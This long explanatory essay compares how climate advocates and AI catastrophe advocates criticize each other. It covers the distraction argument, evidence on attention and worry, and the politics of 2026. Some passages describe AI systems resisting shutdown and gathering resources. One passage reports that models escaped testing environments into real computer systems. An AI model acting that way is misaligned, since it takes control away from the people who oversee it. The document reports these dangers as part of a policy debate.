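# How climate advocates and AI catastrophe advocates criticize each other

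## Who is arguing with whom, and how the quarrel began

Climate advocates campaign, research or write publicly for faster action on climate change. AI catastrophe advocates argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that this calls for action now. Both want governments to restrain a powerful industry, but since about 2023 people have used each cause as an argument against the other. Some environmentalists call AI extinction a distraction from warming and object to the electricity that AI consumes. Opponents of AI regulation, including President Donald Trump, dismiss AI warnings as a repeat of climate alarmism, while some people who work on AI safety liken their own critics to climate deniers. But in 2026, people from both camps began to oppose the same data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

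### The four groups

Two other groups do much of the arguing. One is the accelerationists, who want faster development of AI and other technology and oppose most attempts to slow it. Their best-known strand, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, comes from Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and puts the probability of an AI existential catastrophe at "zero or near zero". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds a similar view. Émile Torres, a philosopher hostile to the movement, set out its reasoning in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. On this account, if the danger is negligible, regulation only delays the benefits. Even if the danger is real, most accelerationists trust the market more than the state and would publish advanced systems openly so that many good ones can counter a bad one.

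AI ethics critics give priority to AI's present harms, such as bias, labor abuses and pollution, and often doubt the extinction warnings. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is a prominent example. Another is Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Baker lists current harms including exploited labor, stolen data and "fueling climate collapse with resource consumption". Torres, also an AI ethics critic, says that on a map five feet square, accelerationists would sit an inch from the philosophical movement behind much AI-safety work, and AI ethics would be about three feet away. Few accelerationists or members of that movement would accept the map, since they regard each other as opponents.

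The groups overlap. Bill McKibben, one of the best-known American climate campaigners, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the short 2023 statement about extinction described below. Sasha Luccioni, who criticized the statement while she was climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, is both a climate advocate and an AI ethics critic. Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime supporter of the Green New Deal, now wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Several leading AI catastrophe advocates run or work at the companies that build AI.

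### Terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, and much of the disagreement about climate change depends on this distinction.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, is now a major funder of AI-safety work. Torres recounts that it formed around 2009 with a focus on global poverty, later added animal welfare, and then shifted much of its leadership and grantmaking toward the far future. The shift rested on longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Longtermists reason that if humanity survives the next century or so and spreads into space, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so preventing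 those lives would be worse than almost any harm to people alive today. People can fear AI without accepting longtermism, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years can object on behalf of people now living.

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who expects catastrophe. Accelerationists pair it with "decel", short for decelerationist. "Doomer" can mislead, because climate writers use "doomism" for the belief that climate catastrophe can no longer be prevented. Most AI catastrophe advocates think an AI catastrophe can still be prevented, which is why they call for a pause, a ban or new rules.

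### The two warnings in brief

The AI extinction argument starts from the pace of progress. Companies are building systems that already match or exceed skilled people at some tasks, and they intend to build ones that exceed people at nearly all tasks, including designing better AI. Developers train these systems rather than writing out their behavior, and they have no reliable way to give a system the goals they intend or to check which goals it has acquired. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any aim, and if it were much more capable than its makers, they could not stop it. Torres describes a race between capabilities research and safety research, in which the expected outcome is that everyone dies if the first produces human-level general AI before the second solves the problem of goals. Competition between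 companies, and between the United States and China, puts anyone who slows down alone at a disadvantage.

The climate case rests on physics and measurements. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat and stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the total grows as long as emissions continue. The Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS*, a fact check of Trump's statements on warming projections, describes these emissions as a key control knob for how much the climate will change. More warming brings deadlier heat, heavier floods, crop losses and higher seas, and some of this harm has already occurred. It also raises the chance of changes that nobody could reverse on a human timescale, such as the loss of large ice sheets. Climate advocates conclude that countries must replace fossil fuels quickly, because every year of delay adds carbon dioxide that later generations cannot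 easily remove.

### From one sentence to a presidential post

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside two other dangers to whole societies, "pandemics and nuclear war". The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, wanted to correct the impression that only "a handful of doomers" held such fears.

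The sentence did not name climate change, and the press release, which listed climate scientists among the statement's supporters, did not explain why. A reporter for Fortune (2023) asked McKibben why he had signed, given the risk of drawing attention away from the climate emergency. McKibben answered that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he still hoped people might "actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion". In VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, AI ethics critics Luccioni and Bender called the statement a misdirection and a media stunt.

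For the next two and a half years the argument stayed mostly among specialists. Then, in February and March 2026, American opinion turned against data centers. Nick Lichtenberg's Fortune article on the politics of AI warnings, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), cites three separate trackers that place the move to majority opposition in those two months. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Over the summer Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict construction, though both had earlier courted the industry. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*, reported nationwide protests in July. People objected for many reasons, electricity bills above all, and few of those reasons concerned extinction.

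Also in July, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems. That month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said AI's builders earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his forecast of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources". He wanted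 a coordinated slowdown and, according to the technology newsletter The Rundown AI, thought it might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Coxon expected people to suspect a marketing stunt and wrote that the post wasn't one. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He also called the word doom "kind of silly". Colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger considered current models low-risk but worried about AI that improves itself.

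Fortune (2026) reported that the post had passed 150 million views by September 10. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his letter drew about 1 million views in two days. Sharma's letter covered more than AI, and Gizmodo quotes its reference to a series of "interconnected crises". All these figures measure how many times X displayed a post, not how many people saw it.

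Coxon's post spread more widely than the earlier ones, although Coxon was more junior than Leike and far more junior than Hinton, who had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. Lichtenberg offers two explanations: anger about data centers had created an audience that did not exist in 2023 or 2024, and online attention builds on itself, because people find a claim more plausible the more often they see it. Both are reasonable guesses, but their effects are hard to separate from those of the July escapes and of Hubinger's public agreement, which no earlier resignation had received in that form. Lichtenberg is right that such a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the view count is not evidence of whether Coxon was correct.

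Members of Congress reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, demanded urgent action. Their proposals included a special session, a select committee and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. But one senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow data-center bill and nothing broader before a six-week recess. The alarm did revive older bipartisan bills, and *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on federal monitoring of AI systems.

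On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon echoed him. President Trump answered on September 14 with six posts on Truth Social, joining an argument that accelerationists and researchers had carried on largely among themselves. The AFP report in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam". About a week later he claimed that the two movements had the same members, writing that those who once predicted that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years were "the people that are now saying that AI is going to kill us". Walker (2026), in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*, replied from the climate side that the climate crisis has already killed millions.

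On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced their bill, which would ban superintelligence outright and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some allies had reservations. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who praised the two lawmakers for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

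### The charges

Coxon's post also revived an older suspicion about AI companies' motives. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that critics think these companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors established firms. This charge and others appear below, each with the causal claim it depends on.

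| Charge | Who makes it | Against whom | Causal claim it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction warnings distract from climate change | AI ethics critics, some climate advocates | AI catastrophe advocates | Concern is limited, so worry about AI displaces worry about warming (the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis) |
| AI extinction is speculation, while climate harm is real | AI ethics critics, some climate advocates | AI catastrophe advocates | No credible path leads from AI development to human extinction |
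| Climate change is the lesser danger | Some AI catastrophe advocates | Climate advocates | Warming is very unlikely to end humanity, and advanced AI could |
| AI's energy use worsens climate change | Climate advocates, AI ethics critics | AI companies and their backers | Data centers' demand keeps fossil-fuel plants open or causes companies to build new ones |
| Critics exaggerate AI's energy use | Accelerationists, some AI catastrophe advocates | Climate advocates, AI ethics critics | AI adds little to total emissions, or its benefits cancel what it adds |
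| AI doom repeats climate alarmism | Accelerationists, Trump | Both camps | The same people, or the same habits of exaggeration, produce both warnings |
| AI-risk skeptics resemble climate deniers | Some AI catastrophe advocates | Accelerationists and other skeptics | Self-interest or wishful thinking, more than evidence, produces the doubt |
| AI doom is marketing | AI ethics critics, Trump's allies | AI companies | Talk of extinction makes products look powerful and brings rules that shut out rivals |
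| Donors have bought AI doom | Accelerationists, some AI ethics critics | AI catastrophe advocates | Effective altruist money creates alarm that would not otherwise exist |
| AI serves as an excuse for fossil-fuel expansion | Climate advocates | Governments, AI companies, oil companies | Promises about AI, or fear of losing a race to China, win approval for fuel projects that would otherwise fail |

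## The claim that AI extinction warnings distract from climate change

People who call AI extinction a distraction from climate change seldom explain how the distraction would happen. Written out, the argument runs:

1. People, newsrooms, donors and legislatures have limited attention, money and time for large dangers.
2. Warnings about AI extinction take a share of what there is.
3. Some of that share would otherwise have gone to climate change.
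4. So AI extinction warnings leave climate change with less.

Calling the warnings a "distraction" adds the judgment that climate change deserved the share more. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2035 could accept all four lines and consider the change in priorities sensible. How the two dangers compare is a separate dispute from the factual part of the charge, which is whether anything has moved from one cause to the other. That depends on the third line, which hardly anyone has tested.

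### Two complaints under one word

Most critics who call talk of extinction a distraction mean that it draws attention away from harm that AI already does, not from climate change. This complaint is older than ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from August 2022, experts worried that stories about superintelligence "may distract from the pressing issues of the day".

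Critics who called AI extinction warnings a distraction began citing climate change on May 30, 2023, the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a fast.ai essay, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted that the statement left out catastrophic climate change, which "has very likely already begun". They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and they suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. But they mentioned climate change only in passing. They wanted higher priority given to AI's effects on inequality and on the power of governments and companies.

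In a TED talk that November, *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, Sasha Luccioni similarly contrasted future existential risks with the damage AI does now, giving carbon emissions, copyright infringement and biased information as examples (Luccioni, 2023). She has a longer record on climate than most people in this argument, and WJCT (2024) lists her as a founding member of Climate Change AI, a volunteer group that wants to use machine learning against global warming. But the emissions she discusses in the talk are AI's own, so her argument is a complaint about both distraction and AI's emissions, and it depends on how much AI emits.

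*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine in 2023, is the fullest statement of the climate version of this claim. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, one of the four a vice president at Google, argued that making AI extinction a global priority would probably draw attention from "more pressing matters outside of AI, such as climate change". Unlike most critics, they explained how this would happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention concentrates on a few subjects. They compared AI extinction to an asteroid strike, which is possible and would be terrible but gets little money, because making it a major priority would take resources from likelier problems. They did not want all research on extinction to stop. They also considered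 AI's emissions minuscule at the time, so their objection was not about data centers.

Critics again called talk of AI extinction a distraction after the warnings of September 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves data centers and AI weapons out of view. On the same day, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) warned that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen. His argument is easy to mistake for the climate version, but the dangers he listed were fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violation and deepfakes in politics, not climate change. In his October essay for Prospect, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he complained instead that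 journalists let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, Prideaux (2026), who writes the newsletter Radically Local, suggests that AI extinction warnings distract from climate change. She describes a neighborhood gathering a few weeks after floods in Nepal and Tibet. Some of her neighbors had called people they knew in the region and got no answer. Others huddled around a phone that showed a meme about a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. She asks whether people are "distracted by a scarecrow while an inferno devours the field". She grants that the AI danger exists, and she is also angry that the public demands stricter proof from climate scientists.

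Her vivid scene is weak evidence that AI warnings draw attention away from climate change. By her own account, the floods had left the headlines before most people registered them. News of distant disasters usually fades that fast, and it did so long before people circulated estimates of extinction risk from AI.

The complaint that AI extinction warnings distract from climate change needs different evidence from the common complaint that they distract from AI's present harms. AI's present harms and AI extinction involve the same technology, the same few companies and often the same regulators, so a reader interested in one may become interested in the other. Climate change has its own scientists, ministries and reporters, and it gains little from greater attention to AI, except when that attention is on data centers. If AI extinction warnings take attention from anything, it could well be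 from topics unrelated to AI, such as climate change. To that extent the climate complaint is more plausible than the common one, although its supporters have gathered less evidence.

### Limited attention is not a fixed quantity

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) replied to a Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of two Cambridge centers that study AI and existential risk, accepted that limited time and money force choices. But he thought scarcity was a reason to study short-term and long-term AI risks together, since specialists who work separately waste effort. That reasoning suits two risks from one technology, but it offers climate advocates very little, because hardly any institution could usefully handle both AI takeover and carbon dioxide.

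The supply of attention can also grow. The members of Congress who asked for a special session on AI in September 2026 were asking for extra lawmaking time. News organizations put far more reporters on Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022, and the stories they dropped to do so presumably came from many beats. Climate change loses nothing if the attention people give a new warning would otherwise have gone to sport, celebrity trials or idle scrolling. The mechanism Richards and colleagues describe shows that a loss of attention is possible, but not which topic would lose it.

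Some AI catastrophe advocates ask why people almost never raise the distraction objection about other subjects. Nobody says that complaints about police incompetence distract from police corruption, or that health care reform distracts from climate change, though these subjects also compete for limited news coverage. These advocates infer that the critics have some other objection. The critics may think the AI danger is imaginary, or they may dislike seeing the people who warn about it gain authority and airtime.

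A skeptic can accept the first of those explanations and still argue that AI extinction warnings distract from climate change. To someone who regards AI takeover as fantasy, the warnings resemble a campaign against demonic possession among police officers. A reformer who cares about police corruption would have good reason to call that campaign a distraction.

The reply also exaggerates how unusual the complaint is. Some conservationists have objected that climate change takes attention that habitat loss and overfishing deserve. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and comes largely from the same fuels that warm the climate, yet campaigners and summit delegates talk more about temperature. It is hard to tell whether that emphasis ever held back clean-air policy. Exposure to dirty air fell in richer countries over the same years, but it might have fallen faster with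 more attention. One cause can crowd out another, and finding out whether it does requires examining the particular pair.

### What happened to concern about AI's present harms

Philosophers have examined the common complaint, that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms, more closely than the complaint about climate change. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed what they call the Distraction Argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of AI extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that these effects,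 if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute the rise to ChatGPT, which also increased fear of AI. AI executives are prominent, but executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually gained influence while playing down dangers. They counter the claim that companies steer debate toward the future with the example of Google's chief executive, who publicly called his image generator's biased output "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Politicians also kept working on present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and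 vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they conceded some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. It also relies on examples, some of which are out of date. The claim that politicians were not writing laws for future AI was fair in 2025, but it is harder to defend after Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence and the rush of proposals that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

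Little of this applies to climate change. Extra hype and investment would hurt the climate by raising electricity demand, even if nobody paid less attention to climate change. Executives' influence over AI policy does not obviously affect energy policy. Only the effect on legislation also applies to climate change, because a parliament that debates superintelligence has less time for other issues.

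Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google searches and grants as evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew after AI extinction entered the news in spring 2023. The claim about searches rests on a simple statistical model of Google data from January 2022 onward. In the model, higher interest in AI extinction went with slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and slightly fewer for copyright. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search. That assumption is unlikely to hold, so the model can rule out a collapse in interest but not a modest loss.

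Grants from 2023 also contradict the idea that talk of extinction immediately deprived its critics of funds. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations plan such grants months ahead, so the 2023 figures would not yet show a gradual shift of money away from this work.

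### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a study by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey panel, in samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

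Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group's headlines described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's as a source of present harm, and the third's as a benefit. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

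Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies split this rating into two, asking how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the 69 hypotheses they tested across the three studies.

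| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | +0.28* (scale 1 to 5) | | +0.25* (1 to 5); +0.31 (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | +0.18* (1 to 5) | | +0.12 (1 to 5); +0.14 (1 to 10) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

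Negative numbers in the lower three rows would indicate that extinction talk distracted people, and only one entry is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of AI's immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third and larger study found no such drop. In the first study, extinction headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of immediate harm too, which is the opposite of distraction, but that effect also weakened on repetition. The safest conclusion is that extinction news had little or no effect on concern about present harms.

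In all groups of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of both kinds of harm about equally. Hoes and Gilardi describe respondents as "much more concerned" about immediate risks, but the difference is in how likely respondents thought the harms were. Someone can think extinction is unlikely and still want governments to guard against it.

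Arvind Narayanan, one of the fast.ai authors, had abandoned the argument more than a year before the paper appeared. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his response to the paper: "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He distinguishes distraction in individual opinion, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, which they did not test, and thinks neither has happened. He thinks that since Biden's executive order, the people who worry about extinction and the people who worry about present harms have often helped each other while refusing to work together.

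The experiments do not settle the question for climate change, although the LessWrong post calls them "rather definitive". They tested concern about AI's immediate harms among people who had just read five headlines. They did not test whether months of such headlines change what people care about, and they could not test what editors, donors or legislators do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

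Hoes and Gilardi's published results contain nothing on climate change. One of the 19 outcomes they measured, the "importance of other societal issues", might be relevant, but they don't report a result for it in the article. Their data are public, so another researcher could check.

### Worry and attention behave differently

A hypothesis in psychology called the finite pool of worry would support the third line of the argument. It holds that growing concern about one danger lowers concern about others. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, brought it into climate research in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), taking the phrase from earlier work by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. She later pointed to the years after the September 11 attacks, when Americans worried more about terrorism and less about the environment,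 and to the 2008 financial crisis, when concern about climate change fell.

Those examples fit the hypothesis, but they also fit simpler ones. A recession makes people poorer, so they may see climate policy as less affordable even if their capacity for worry isn't used up. COVID-19 was a better test, because it frightened nearly everyone at once and researchers had asked people about climate change shortly before it began.

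Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020. In *Effect of "Finite Pool of Worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), they reported little sign that concern about climate change had diminished. Respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. Because the same people were surveyed twice, a change in who answered could not explain the result. But the study covered only two points in time, and June 2020 fell after the first wave of deaths in Britain had peaked.

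Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues then separated worry from attention, which the original hypothesis had conflated. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), they found that people who grew more worried about COVID-19 did not become less worried about climate change. If anything, the two worries rose together. But as people's attention to the pandemic increased, their attention to climate change fell.

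If AI warnings harm the climate cause, the damage will probably show first in how much attention people give to warming, not in how much they worry about it. A person can remain just as worried, and say so to a pollster, while reading and talking about warming less, which means polls of concern would miss the loss. Politicians respond to worry at elections, but from week to week they respond more to what fills the news and their inboxes. The pandemic is an extreme comparison, though, because it closed schools and killed millions, while AI extinction has so far been a subject that people read about.

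American polls are consistent with the part of this about worry. According to *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Cymposium, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, Gallup found in March 2026 that 44 percent of Americans worried "a great deal" about climate change, near the highest share it has recorded. By then, extinction warnings had been appearing intermittently for three years. The figure cannot show how worried people would have been without those warnings, and it predates the much larger wave of them in September.

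Some people pay attention to both issues. Bill McKibben signed the 2023 extinction statement after decades of climate campaigning. Hopkins (2026), in the political newsletter *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, ranks AI as the higher priority but denies that climate change "should take a back seat". Andy Revkin, a veteran climate journalist, told his newsletter's readers on September 9 to look into the warnings "whether your concern is climate change or political change or whatever".

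Revkin's newsletter, which covers climate and sustainability, is also a small example of what critics fear. He published three pieces on AI doom there between September 9 and 14. It is unclear whether they replaced climate pieces, but they took up some of his readers' limited time that week.

### How large a share AI extinction has taken

For most of the period since 2023, the second line of the argument was barely true. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, describes the open letters and speaking tours of 2023, then says "we moved on". People used AI for work and for planning children's parties, and public talk of extinction faded.

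Campaigners had found it hard to rally people around AI extinction risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which AI's threats to jobs and children mobilized them most and existential risk mobilized them least, in every demographic group. A message that mobilizes so few people is unlikely to have drawn many away from a large movement such as climate activism. But a frightening headline can still catch people's attention without mobilizing them.

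AI's share of public attention became large in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows a single post in Coxon's thread with 24.1 million views within two days. In October, the journalist Chico Harlan wrote in The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) that AI, one of two frightening human-made dangers, had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". That matches the general impression of AI's rise, but this impression doesn't show how many climate stories disappeared.

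Counts of climate coverage cast doubt on AI as the main cause of any decline. The Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, which tracks newspapers and broadcasters around the world, recorded a peak in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the extinction statement followed in May 2023. Coverage had therefore fallen from its peak before AI extinction was a regular news story, so that earlier fall needs another explanation. A war in Europe, inflation and several elections were also competing for coverage. AI may still have slowed a recovery, or it may be taking space in late 2026 that would otherwise have gone to climate stories.

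Climate change receives far more philanthropic money than AI safety. The ClimateWorks Foundation, which tracks climate philanthropy, estimated that foundations and individuals gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to reduce climate change in 2023. Philanthropic spending on AI safety that year was roughly $100 million. If all of that money had come from climate budgets, climate giving would have fallen by about 1 percent. AI-safety funding has probably grown a good deal since then, so the ratio is less lopsided now.

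Most AI-safety money did not come out of climate budgets. Its largest source has been donors tied to effective altruism, and when that movement turned toward the far future, its original cause, global poverty, was more likely than climate to have lost funding. However, a young philanthropist choosing a first cause in 2026 might pick AI where an older one picked climate, and that loss would take years to appear in the totals.

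Richards and colleagues' mechanism seems most likely to apply to lawmaking time, since a legislature's calendar is close to fixed. But AI had little to displace in the United States in autumn 2026, because a major climate bill had poor prospects under a president who calls global warming a scam, with or without Coxon. The danger to climate policy is greater in a legislature that would pass such a bill if it found the time, because a season of AI hearings could take up the time it needs.

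### What a decisive test would measure

An experiment could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's design with climate outcomes. Rating scales are a weak measure of distraction because people can raise every rating at once. Researchers would do better to have participants divide something limited, such as a sum of money among charities, ten minutes among articles, or three requests to their member of Congress. If people who had just read about AI extinction devoted less to climate change than other participants did, the critics would have their first direct evidence. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

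The experiment would also need a group that read equally alarming news about something else, such as a new virus or a war, because any gripping story takes attention from other stories. The charge against AI catastrophe advocates is interesting only if their warnings take more attention from climate change than other alarming news does, or take it for longer.

Coxon's post is close to a natural experiment on news coverage. He resigned on September 8 for reasons unrelated to climate news, so a sudden change in climate coverage that week would be hard to attribute to the climate itself. Researchers could count climate stories in the same outlets before and after, compare them with the same weeks in earlier years, and see which subjects shrank as AI coverage grew. They would need to treat disaster coverage separately, because the floods in Nepal had raised climate coverage shortly before and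 it would have fallen again anyway. If AI stories mainly replaced technology, business and entertainment stories, the third line of the argument would not hold for the press.

Records of donations and legislative activity take longer to appear. Grant databases could show whether foundations that once funded climate work have moved money to AI safety. Growth in AI safety alone would not show such a shift. Legislative calendars could show whether AI hearings replaced climate hearings in committees that handle both. The most informative cases would be those in which a climate bill was ready for a vote and then lost its place on the calendar.

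## Which danger is worse, and what counts as proof

People who call AI extinction a distraction from climate change assume that climate change matters more. Many AI catastrophe advocates believe the opposite. Although few of them deny that warming is dangerous, they expect humanity to survive it, but not to survive an AI that is far more capable than its makers and has the wrong goals. Climate advocates object to ranking a guess about the future above a death toll that is already rising.

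### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known version of the comparison on May 5, 2023, days after he announced that he had left Google, when he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. His reason was that for climate change "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". The South China Morning Post's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’*, which carries the interview, also quotes him calling climate change "a huge risk too".

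Within three days a Fortune headline had turned "more urgent" into "a bigger threat". One danger can be more urgent than another without being bigger, if it will arrive sooner or takes longer to prepare for. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) is more careful in the article itself. It reports that Hinton wanted companies to keep developing AI while putting "comparable resources" into making it safe. He considered a pause "utterly unrealistic" because China would not join it.

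Hinton's contrast is less sharp than it sounds. "Stop burning carbon" is a simple remedy only if we ignore the politics of getting everyone to do it. "Stop building more capable systems" is an equally simple remedy for AI, and the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would require roughly that. Hinton rejected stopping because rivals would carry on, but the same fear has held back climate policy for decades. Ending emissions also would not make everything okay, because the carbon dioxide already in the air would last for centuries.

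A country that gives up coal can run on wind, sunlight or nuclear power, but nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and be sure of its goals. This difference is a good argument for more AI-safety research, but a weaker one for moving campaigners from climate to AI, because someone deciding where effort will do the most good might well prefer the problem with a known solution.

### Ord's estimates

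Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, put numbers on the ranking in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, restates the main figures:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
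| Pandemics | 1 in 30 |
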